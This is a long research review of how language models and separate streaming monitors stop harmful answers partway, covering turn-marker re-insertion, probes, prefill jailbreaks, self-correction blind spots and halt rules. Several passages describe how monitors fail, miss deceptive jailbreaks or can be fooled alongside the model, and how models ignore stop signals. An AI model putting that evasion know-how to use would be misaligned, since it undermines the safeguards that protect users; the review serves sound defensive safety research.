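Chat software wraps every message in special tokens that show whose turn it is. A short sequence of these tokens, here called the turn marker, comes just before each of the model's answers. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker again partway through a harmful answer, and the model often stopped and refused. The marker carries no information about harm, so the model must have drawn on the text it had already written. The paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, is by a different team from the one that designed the reset token.

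Their method has two versions. In one, the software pauses at regular depths, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the answer. It adds the turn marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. If not, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. The other version also adds the marker, but reads the hidden state *h* at one of the marker's tokens instead of letting the model write. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, then computes

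P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* holds a weight for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software halts the answer. Neither version changes the model's own weights.

Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful answers to test the method deep into a response. They fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four benchmarks, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models up to the first 2,500 tokens of these answers as a prefix. Models without an added defence had 50 tokens in which to refuse, and the researchers searched those tokens for refusal phrases.

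Several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, refused nearly all the requests in one benchmark when they wrote their own opening, but fewer than 10% after a 25-token harmful prefix. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer prefixes, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. With the turn marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with refusal rates as ranges over the four benchmarks. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It shows refusals in the first two rows and alarms from the checks in the others.

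| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Turn marker, then up to 20 tokens | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Turn marker, then probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

Recovery training here is the method of Qi and colleagues, whose examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, so its weakness at 500 tokens is unsurprising. It did far better than no defence, but its protection weakened with depth, while the probe stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the probe raised false alarms on at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers, and the 20-token version on at most 0.6%. The marker therefore doesn't simply make the model refuse whatever it reads.

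Simply asking the model whether its answer was harmful also worked well on Gemma. This supports the view in a different way, since the model could judge the text when asked. However, this method was less selective, and it failed on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they give a useful verdict.

A constant refusal rate at every depth does not contradict the race model, in which stopping gets harder as less of the answer remains, because the test measures only whether the check detects the harm, not whether it does so before the content becomes usable. A refusal after 2,500 harmful tokens may well come too late, so the interval between checks matters a great deal. Suppose that checks are perfect and instantaneous, and that answers become usable after 120 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 40, like the invented ones in the earlier table. About 31% of the answers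 are already usable if the first check comes at 100 tokens, compared with only about 1% if it comes at 25.

Zhang and colleagues did check every 25 tokens when they tested jailbreaks, in which the model writes the harmful text itself, without a supplied prefix. Without a defence, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma more than half the time on average. The probe cut that average to 2%. Recovery training did not lower the success rate of one of the four, which was 92% without the training and 94% with it.

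Fine-tuning also weakened the recovery training far more than the probe. After 50 updates on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected over 99% of harmful prefixes after 1,000 updates, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A model can evidently lose a learned habit of turning back while keeping the information that should prompt it.

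The percentages come from 2025 models, so they don't describe today's leading systems. Later research has added to the explanation of why the marker works.

### Why the signal appears at the turn marker

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the last token the model had written and at an inserted turn marker. Before the answer began, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart. As the answers grew longer, the two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart at the marker but harder to tell apart at the last written token.

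A likely reason is that the hidden state helps predict different things at the two positions, although both have access to the growing evidence of what the answer is about. At an ordinary token, it mainly has to predict the next word, which depends on grammar and the current sentence. In the middle of a list of ingredients, the next word is probably another ingredient whether the recipe is for soup or poison. At the turn marker, the next word begins an answer, and safety training has made that word depend heavily on whether the conversation is harmful, so a summary of the harm is useful there.

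The difference also appears in the full hidden states, not only in plots, which reduce thousands of numbers to two and can hide information. Probes trained on the full states classified over 99.5% of examples correctly at the marker, and did consistently worse at the last written token in every model family. Inserting a single token from the marker, such as the word "assistant", worked about as well as inserting the whole sequence, while a line break was much less effective. In one example from Gemma, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text, then rose sharply at the marker.

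Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced where in a model a refusal takes shape. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at one position. The researchers used probes to measure how well each part's output distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure support for refusing, they converted the hidden state into a score *z* for each word and computed

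refusal evidence = ln Σ e^*z*(refusal words) − ln Σ e^*z*(compliance words).

They then recorded how much each part of each layer raised this number, and how much larger the increase was for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Across 18 pairs of base and trained models, the probes could already detect harm in the base models, and later training did not systematically improve detection. But in every pair, the trained model's feed-forward parts added more refusal evidence for harmful requests than the base model's did, mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Altering the attention parts shifted the refusal evidence, and restoring the later feed-forward parts to their original values removed much of that shift, so the two stages are at least partly causally linked.

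Weng and colleagues found that in six reasoning models, the harmfulness of a request stayed readable throughout the reasoning. The extra refusal evidence was weak at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. If models compute refusals mainly when an answer is about to begin, a marker that signals the start of an answer should make them compute one. This explanation of Any-Depth Alignment is plausible but untested, because Weng and colleagues studied harmful requests rather than harmful prefixes and did not insert markers partway through an answer.

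This view would also explain why extra reflection often achieves little. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the first token of four models' reasoning. For both harmful and harmless requests, the probes predicted whether the final answer would refuse with 76–88% accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. They also cut the reasoning at several points and generated eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. When only 20% of the reasoning was kept, average disagreement was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

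The reasoning sometimes appeared to change course, with sentences favouring refusal followed by sentences favouring help, or the reverse. In about 74% of these cases, the outcome was already nearly certain before the change. Ri and colleagues' result is some evidence against the idea that a model needs only a chance to reconsider, because these models had ample room to reconsider and rarely did. A cue seems to work only if it reaches the point where the model produces a refusal, and text that merely resembles second thoughts may not reach it.

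### How far the likeness to trigger failure goes

The models without a defence behaved much like people on trials with a trigger failure. They seldom reversed course, even when most of a 3,500-token answer was still to come. Many did when the software inserted a marker, so the stop process was available but nothing had started it.

Differences in cause and frequency weaken the likeness to human trigger failures. A person may fail to trigger because of a lapse of attention, in which case the signal never registered properly. On this view, the signal did register in the model but had no effect on what it wrote. Human trigger failures are also occasional, and the same person usually stops on the next trial. After a 25-token prefix, some models failed on more than nine requests in ten, so failure is a regular feature of how they respond.

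The remedy also differs. A louder tone might help a person notice a stop signal during an action, but the turn marker doesn't strengthen a signal within the answer. In the model's input, it ends the answer and opens a new one, with the harmful text now part of the conversation so far. A closer human parallel would be a speaker who notices what they have been saying only when someone interrupts. The model might not even detect the harm until the marker. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with that, so evidence that the model detects harm while it is still writing has to come from readings at ordinary tokens, such as those of Chua and colleagues.

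### Mistakes a model corrects only in someone else's text

If models often fail to act on what they represent, the same gap should appear with mistakes unrelated to harm. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. A model that corrects the user's error can recognise it, so ignorance can't explain a failure to correct the same error in its own text.

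Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B had recovered from 11.7% of the errors presented as its own. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning switched on. Models that always reason before answering had little or no blind spot.

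Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In most of the common training sets for models without reasoning, at least 90% of the example answers contained at most one word such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets generated by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and almost none of the examples were. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of why safety training is shallow.

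Another experiment gave results similar to those of Any-Depth Alignment. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's hidden states when an error was its own and when the same error was the user's. Subtracting this average difference from the hidden state at the error's last token made two models correct themselves more often. When the change was very strong, Llama sometimes wrote its own turn marker before the correction, as if the text so far had come from someone else. But "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so there appear to be at least two ways to start a correction.

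It is not clear whether authorship itself matters, because an error in the user's message also comes in an earlier turn, and the model begins a new answer after it. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate authorship from the change of turn, and inserting a turn marker also changes both.

The 64.5% also does not measure how often models overlook mistakes they could have fixed, because the errors were planted, not the models' own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, and may not have known better about the rest. The claim that the model already knows is therefore weaker for ordinary mistakes than the 64.5% suggests. It may be stronger for harm, since recognizing that a text explains how to hurt someone is usually easier than finding a faulty step in a proof.

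Probes give similar evidence for errors of another kind. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes information about the right answer as "present but not used". In one of its tests, a probe examined only cases in which the model had answered wrongly. The probe picked out the right answer from about 50 candidates 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by guessing.

### Stop signals that models do not follow

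The view predicts that a suitable cue will make a model stop. Reasoning models make this testable because they end their reasoning with a special token and then write the answer. Some systems save computation by inserting this token early, once the model seems to have settled on an answer.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning after an end-of-reasoning token, where the answer should be, and later write a second one. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 23–34% of cases in QwQ-32B and 16–28% in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, depending on the method for choosing when to stop. In two other models the rate was below 3%.

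On a set of mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model never wrote extra text when it had ended its reasoning by itself. When the system cut the reasoning short, extra text became more common and tended to be longer the more reasoning the system removed. It appeared in about 40% of cases when almost all the reasoning was gone. The model received the signal to stop each time, but the signal worked best when the model was nearly finished.

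Koh and colleagues suspected that the signal received too little attention from later tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares, so adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 55 before the shares are computed. Adding 4 to the inserted token's score lowered the rate in the 14-billion-parameter model from 16.3% to 3.8% and made the answers about half as long. Inserting the token twice lowered the rate to 4.4%, and preceding the token immediately with a phrase announcing the answer lowered the rate to 0.1%. Forbidding the second token made the answers longer and less accurate, because the model kept reasoning with no way to mark the end.

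A stop signal can reach a model and have little effect. A stronger signal often helps, but in QwQ-32B it lowered the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues attribute the remainder to a habit the model learned in training.

Instructions given before the answer can fail too. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Across the five models, an explicit instruction to answer without any reasoning lowered the rate of visible reasoning on these problems from 99.7% to 62.0%, and accuracy dropped by about 15 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions, the same instruction lowered the rate from 5.2% to 0.1% with little loss of accuracy.

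These signals come before the answer begins, so they test restraint rather than cancellation. The results still suggest that a model may fail to comply because the reasoning is useful. Visible reasoning persisted most on the problems where it contributed most to the answer. When Koh and colleagues strengthened the signal, accuracy in the affected cases fell from 84.1% to 68.2% on one set of school mathematics problems, so some of the unwanted reasoning had also been useful there.

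A harmful answer is different, because a model can refuse without finishing it. The cues also differ in training, where many refusals come directly after a turn marker but the end-of-reasoning token mostly follows complete reasoning. A cue may work only in circumstances like those in which the model learned it. If so, the turn marker's success is weak evidence that another signal, such as a warning inserted mid-sentence, would stop a harmful answer.

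### What an accurate probe can show

A probe that detects harm with 99.5% accuracy seems to show that the model has the information, but it does not prove that the model could act on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that the model's later layers may never use what the probe reads.

The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* may have the first of these problems. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training text came from the same fine-tuned GPT model that produced the test prefixes, although the main text describes the training data differently. The harmless text came from other collections. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that GPT model's style as well as harm. Its success against jailbreaks suggests that style is not the whole explanation, because in those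 tests the models wrote the harmful text themselves.

Experiments can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B will call a statement true or false. They broke the model's hidden states into thousands of simpler features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both reversed the answer for 13–27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little influence on the answer.

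*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the direction that registered harm was almost at right angles to the change that accompanied a refusal. Strengthening the harm signal in a middle layer raised the chance of refusal words there, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. A model can evidently carry a harm signal that does not by itself make it refuse. This is less surprising given Weng and colleagues' finding that base models carry one too, since a model has to distinguish a recipe for poison from a recipe for soup to predict the next word of either.

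The version of Any-Depth Alignment in which the model writes its own refusal is therefore better evidence for the view than the probe is, despite its lower scores, because it shows the model acting on the information. A cue was not enough for a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With the turn marker, it refused noticeably less often than better-aligned models did, although the probe still detected nearly all the harm.

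Training may supply the missing link. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both at the end of a request and during the answer. For harmful text, the added penalty was

max(0, *m* − *a*) + max(0, *m* − *r*),

where *a* and *r* measure how closely the hidden states point in the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is the level that both should reach. The penalty disappears only when both signals are strong. Jailbreaks then succeeded 4.7 times less often against Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 times less often against Qwen-2.5-7B, and Llama refused fewer harmless requests than before. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals and acted on the request as well as the answer, so the improvement may owe as much to better openings as to better stopping partway through.

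## The view that a separate monitor should do the stopping

The turn marker helps only if the model responds to it by refusing. Some developers would rather not rely on the model for this, so they use a separate monitor to stop the answer, usually a smaller model that reads the text as it appears.

Anthropic guards Claude with separate monitors. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, one classifier screens the request and another scores the answer token by token. Together they cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

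One argument for a separate monitor is that it only has to judge the text, while the model writing the answer tends to continue whatever it has begun. A longer harmful prefix should therefore give the monitor more evidence. The monitor also has its own weights, so fine-tuning that removes the model's tendency to correct itself doesn't affect the monitor. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, add that a company can update its monitor without retraining the model, which may belong to another company.

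A separate monitor is the closest counterpart to the stop process in the independent race model, but people who run an open language model on their own computers can leave the monitor out.

### Judging an unfinished answer

A monitor has to decide repeatedly while the answer is still being written, whereas a classifier that judges finished answers decides once, with the full text. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) give the example of an answer that starts to explain how to make a compound and could become a refusal, a textbook summary or a usable recipe. According to *FreoStream* (2026), monitors commonly block sensitive but harmless text and let some jailbreaks through because they haven't seen the rest of the answer.

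To measure how much the missing text matters, Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on both complete answers and fragments that grew one token at a time.

| Classifier | False alarms, complete answers | False alarms, fragments | Harmful answers caught, complete | Harmful answers caught, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
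| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

False alarms caused most of the damage, partly because a classifier that checks after every token has many chances to raise one. The largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, may also have reacted more to the subject of the request than to what the answer said. In this collection, 98.8% of the harmful answers and 37.5% of the harmless ones responded to harmful requests, so a rule that halted every answer to a harmful request would have scored almost exactly what that classifier scored on fragments.

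Li and colleagues then built a monitor for fragments, the Streaming Content Monitor. They trained it on about 29,000 answers with labels for individual words. A language model picked out the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude, since a harmful sentence can contain harmless nouns, but they found it more reliable than the two others they tried.

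The monitor learned to predict both the word labels and the label of the whole answer. An extra penalty tied the two together:

penalty = −ln(1 − *c* + *c* × *m*),

where *c* is the predicted probability that the complete answer is harmful and *m* is the highest score of any token in it. If *c* is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, it drops to 0.09. The monitor thus learned to find at least one harmful token in any answer it considered harmful. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%, although its false alarms also fell, from 2.3% to 0.7%.

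All three sizes of the monitor scored above 95% on macro F1, a measure that balances missed harm against false alarms. On average, the monitor halted harmful answers after reading 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in the collection averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. That is early enough to cut off most of a long set of instructions but too late to prevent an insult. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar text.

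*SentGuard* (2026) instead checks whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. The software holds each sentence in a small buffer until the monitor approves it.

### Teaching a monitor where harm begins

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a label for a whole answer doesn't specify where the harm starts. If developers label every token of a harmful answer as harmful, the monitor learns to associate openings such as "The" and "This" with harm.

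To train the monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled where the harm starts in an answer, as they describe in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. They cut each harmful answer after every token and had several language models complete each fragment. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial. A large model then judged the fragment without considering what might come next, and the first token to pass both tests was labelled as the start of the harm. The second test was necessary because models may produce harmful completions even from an innocent fragment.

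Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use that same tendency as a warning. Their monitor, StreamGuard, forecasts harm that has not yet appeared. For each training fragment, they sampled 16 completions from four models and set the target to

risk = (harm₁ + harm₂ + … + harm₁₆) / 16,

where each harm score lies between 0 and 1. If 12 completions are fully harmful and the other four harmless, the target is 0.75, even if the fragment itself contains nothing objectionable. A monitor trained in this way can halt an answer before the harmful content begins. But the completions show what those four models would write, and a more careful model might have turned the same fragment into a refusal.

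A more basic problem is that a monitor may learn to ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues at Astroware AI found this in the first version of their monitor. In its training data, 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so judging the request alone was nearly enough to classify the answers. They tested the monitor on 332 pairs of answers to the same request, in which one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The monitor correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. When it did flag a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began, so it was in effect filtering requests, even though it acted during the answer.

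To correct this, Lenin and colleagues wrote about 106,000 further answers in matched pairs. About half of the harmful ones began safely and then turned harmful at a known point. They trained a copy of the monitor on these pairs and averaged its weights with the original's. Across six benchmarks, false alarms fell from 23.0% to 14.3% and missed harmful answers from 30.2% to 19.5%. In an earlier round, however, the averaged monitor detected only 47.6% of the mid-answer changes, while the copy alone detected 72.6% but scored worse on the benchmarks. Developers who care most about stopping partway might therefore prefer a monitor other than the one with the best overall score.

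### Turning scores into a halt

A monitor scores each token, but developers still have to decide which scores should end the answer. Halting at the first score above a threshold is fast, but one misleading word can stop a harmless answer.

Li and colleagues instead halt the answer once the monitor has flagged *k* tokens in total. As they raised *k* from 1 to 10, the share of justified halts rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small *k* for children's services and a larger one for customer support.

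Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, which filters out isolated spikes at the cost of one extra token. HaloGuard 2.0 adds an exception for very high scores. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the answer is harmful as of token *t*, it halts when

*p*(*t*) ≥ 0.975, or both *p*(*t* − 1) and *p*(*t*) ≥ 0.70.

With scores of 0.20, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.72, the monitor would stop the answer at the fifth token rather than the second, because the 0.80 has no other high score next to it. A single score of 0.98 would stop the answer at once.

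The exception exists for very short answers. A one-word answer can do harm if the question supplies the details, and a rule that needs a long run of high scores can never catch it. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, for example, needs three high scores in a row, so it misses any harmful answer of one or two tokens. Such short answers are rare in most benchmarks, so this weakness barely affects the published results.

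Harm can also build up without any single token looking bad. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, track a cumulative risk:

*R*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₜ),

where *q* is the risk added by each token. The total can never fall, and the answer can be halted when it reaches 0.5. A run of tokens that each add a risk of only 0.02 gets there after 35 tokens. Long harmless answers can drift over the limit too, and on one of the two test sets most false alarms occurred in the longest fifth of the answers. Across three writing models and both sets, TRACE halted between 2.7% and 8.1% of harmless answers. It reads the writing model's hidden states, so it is less separate than a monitor that reads only text.

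### How late the halt comes

Kavumba and colleagues measured timing on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, and counted a halt as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. They measured false alarms on harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous ones.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
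| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Answers that the monitor should stop but never does correspond to trigger failures. Qwen3Guard-Stream misses 7.9% of the answers it should stop, so it could not reach a 95% stopping rate even if it responded instantly.

StreamGuard's balance between timely stops and false alarms also depends on how its training targets are set. When each target was the worst of the 16 completions instead of the average, the monitor halted 95.1% of the harmful answers on time, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. With the mildest completion as the target, it halted 82.5% of them on time, with 4.1% false alarms.

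The test is lenient, because a complete harmful sentence may already be usable. It is also a poor measure of stopping late in an answer, since the first harmful sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of cases. A monitor that judged only the request could do well on it. Qwen3Guard-Stream performed worse when the text included the model's reasoning, which is long and loosely organised, and detected harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

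Computing the score adds little further delay. In tests by Kavumba and colleagues, monitors took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took almost as long as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to write a token, and about a tenth as long as a 70-billion-parameter model takes. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for enough evidence.

Published speeds can understate a monitor's delay, though. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token for HaloGuard 2.0 when it monitors 64 answers at once, but that figure is the computing time divided among the answers. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds, and every answer has to wait for the whole step. In that time, a model that writes a token every 10 milliseconds would have written two more tokens, so the monitor would have to read several tokens per step to keep up.

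### Interrupting an answer and repairing it

Stopping an answer partway leaves the user with an incomplete one. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interrupts the answer and then repairs it, modelled on Levelt's account of how speakers correct themselves. The system aims to prevent leaks of private information, where revealing a name or address can do harm within a few tokens.

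A small classifier reads the writing model's hidden states after each token and scores them for harm. The system interrupts the model when the average score over the last few tokens passes a threshold. Averaging smooths out spikes but delays the alarm, so the system holds back the newest tokens from the user and discards them if an alarm comes. It then inserts an instruction to revise the passage and has the model continue from the last words the user saw, so the user notices only a brief pause.

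Fu and colleagues tested the system on four models. The classifier was right about 97% of the time and usually detected a leak within 10 tokens. It took longer with Llama 2, probably because that model tends to open with pleasantries. The models' success at guessing people's personal attributes from their writing fell from 45% to 3%, and their success at repeating another user's private details fell from 29% to 2%. The system added 2% to generation time and 8% to the wait for the first token, and it barely affected performance on a test of ordinary conversation.

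*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar experiment, in which the software held back 40 tokens and let the model try again up to five times. The share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the wait was 101 tokens. Repair brings back some of the dependence that a separate monitor was meant to remove, because the model that wrote the harmful text must also write its replacement.

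TRACE can also weaken the go process directly, by changing the answer without interrupting it. Garg and colleagues sorted the writing model's hidden states into 800 recurring patterns and identified those that were more common in harmful answers. Whenever one of these patterns appears, the system shifts the hidden state towards the nearest harmless one, even if the cumulative risk has not reached its limit.

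Across the six combinations of model and test set, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 63–87% to 6–59%. The refusal rate for requests that had previously received safe answers changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. By contrast, pushing the model towards refusal at every token blocked every harmful request but also made it refuse at least 92% of the others. In three of the six combinations, TRACE failed one of the researchers' four checks on text quality.

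### Missing information, expense and shared mistakes

A monitor that reads only text may lack information that the writing model has. A small monitor might not understand an answer in a rare language or a code that a larger model can write. The monitor could read the model's hidden states as well, but Kavumba and colleagues object that this ties the monitor to one version of one model. A result from Garg and colleagues partly addresses this objection. When they trained detectors for one model on labelled answers from another, F1 stayed within 0.055 of the result from training on the model's own answers.

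*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) supports combining a model's internal signals with a separate monitor. On conversations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a simple probe on the model's hidden states resisted jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A two-stage system with both a probe and a small separate classifier was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and needed about a hundredth of the computing power.

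Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it used to be. Anthropic's first version added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that this estimate assumed, for simplicity, that the classifiers read complete outputs instead of a stream. *Exstill* gives a later figure of about 1%, with 0.05% of harmless queries refused over a month of real use. That refusal rate is not comparable with HaloGuard 2.0's benchmark rate of 14.3%, because benchmarks contain far more harmless answers on sensitive subjects than ordinary traffic does.

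A monitor designed for complete answers has to reread the whole answer so far at each check. If it checks a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it reads 6,720 tokens in total, whereas a streaming monitor reads each token once, for a total of 640.

The hardest objection to answer is that the monitor and the model may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of jailbreaks and the monitor misses 20% of those answers, so 2% of jailbreaks succeed. If the jailbreaks that work on the model also tend to work on the monitor, the monitor might miss 60% of the harmful answers, and 6% of jailbreaks would succeed. Shared mistakes are plausible because developers often build the monitor from the same family of models as the model it checks, and language models supply many of its training labels. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 7.0% of harmful answers on one benchmark but 30.1% on another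 that includes deliberately deceptive requests.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the overlap between jailbreaks that fool the model and those that fool the monitor can be small. If the 4.4% of jailbreaks that still worked were among the 86% that had worked before, the classifiers stopped about 95% of those that had fooled the model. However, the classifier that screens requests stopped some of these, and the jailbreaks were synthetic. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also look for requests that fool both it and the model.

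## Does stopping get harder as the harmful text grows?

A longer harmful prefix gives a model more evidence of harm, but it also gives the model more harmful text to continue from and leaves less of the answer to stop. Researchers have measured the combined effect by cutting off harmful answers at different points and letting models continue them. Their results conflict, even for models from the same family.

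### Ten models after short prefixes

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called C2-Eval to measure how well models correct themselves before any special training. They took 500 harmful requests from a public dataset, each with a harmful answer of more than 80 tokens. They prefilled the first 10 to 80 tokens of each answer, in steps of 10, and had the model write 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens from each prefill. GPT-4o judged whether each continuation contained a correction, and a model's score at a given prefill length is the share that did.

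The second column below is calculated from the published scores, which give the result after 10 tokens and the average over all eight depths.

| Model | Corrections after 10 tokens | Average after 20 to 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96% | 96% |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85% | 85% |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 67% | 61% |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 56% | 37% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31% | 20% |
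| Qwen2 0.5B | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17% | 18% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13% | 13% |

These are open models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. They show that some models could already correct themselves partway through an answer when Anwar and colleagues wrote that language models lacked this ability. Larger models did not reliably do better, since Qwen2 7B corrected itself far more often than a Qwen2 model with ten times as many parameters. Safety training did not guarantee a higher score either. Vicuna, the only model without it, had a higher overall average than two of the safety-trained Qwen2 models.

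The effect of depth varied widely between models. ChatGLM4, Zephyr and the smallest Qwen2 corrected themselves at least a third less often after the first 10 tokens, while Llama3-Instruct's correction rate stayed at 96%. Llama2-Chat corrected itself more often on subjects where the harm was moderate or severe than on those where it was mild, such as insults.

GPT-4o's judgements add some uncertainty. When two of the researchers checked 100 of them, they found it had missed 15.4% of the real corrections and had wrongly reported a correction in 14.6% of the other continuations. If those rates held for every model, no model could score above 84.6%, and a model that never corrected itself would still score 14.6%. Several scores fall outside that range, so the judge's errors must vary between models. These errors are much too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but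 a model that scores 15% may have made almost no corrections.

### Corrections that come after the harm

The scores of Llama2-Chat and Vicuna fell at first as the prefix grew, then rose again, an odd pattern that doesn't show in the averages. Xu and colleagues suggested that this happens because a longer prefix gives the model more evidence of harm, and because some models tend to add a warning after finishing the harmful part.

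To test this, they let both models write up to 256 tokens instead of 32. Corrections became more common and still tended to increase with the length of the prefix. They then had GPT-4o separate timely corrections, which come before the harmful content is complete, from delayed ones. The share of timely corrections fell almost steadily as the prefix grew. Delay was more common in Vicuna, which comes from the same base model as Llama2-Chat but has had much less safety training.

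In one published example of delayed correction, Llama2-Chat gave no warning after prefixes of 10, 20, 30 or 50 tokens, but gave one after prefixes of 40, 60, 70 and 80. Each warning followed a finished point in a list of methods, when a reader already had the method. The example has only one continuation per prefix length, so it illustrates the pattern but adds little evidence for it.

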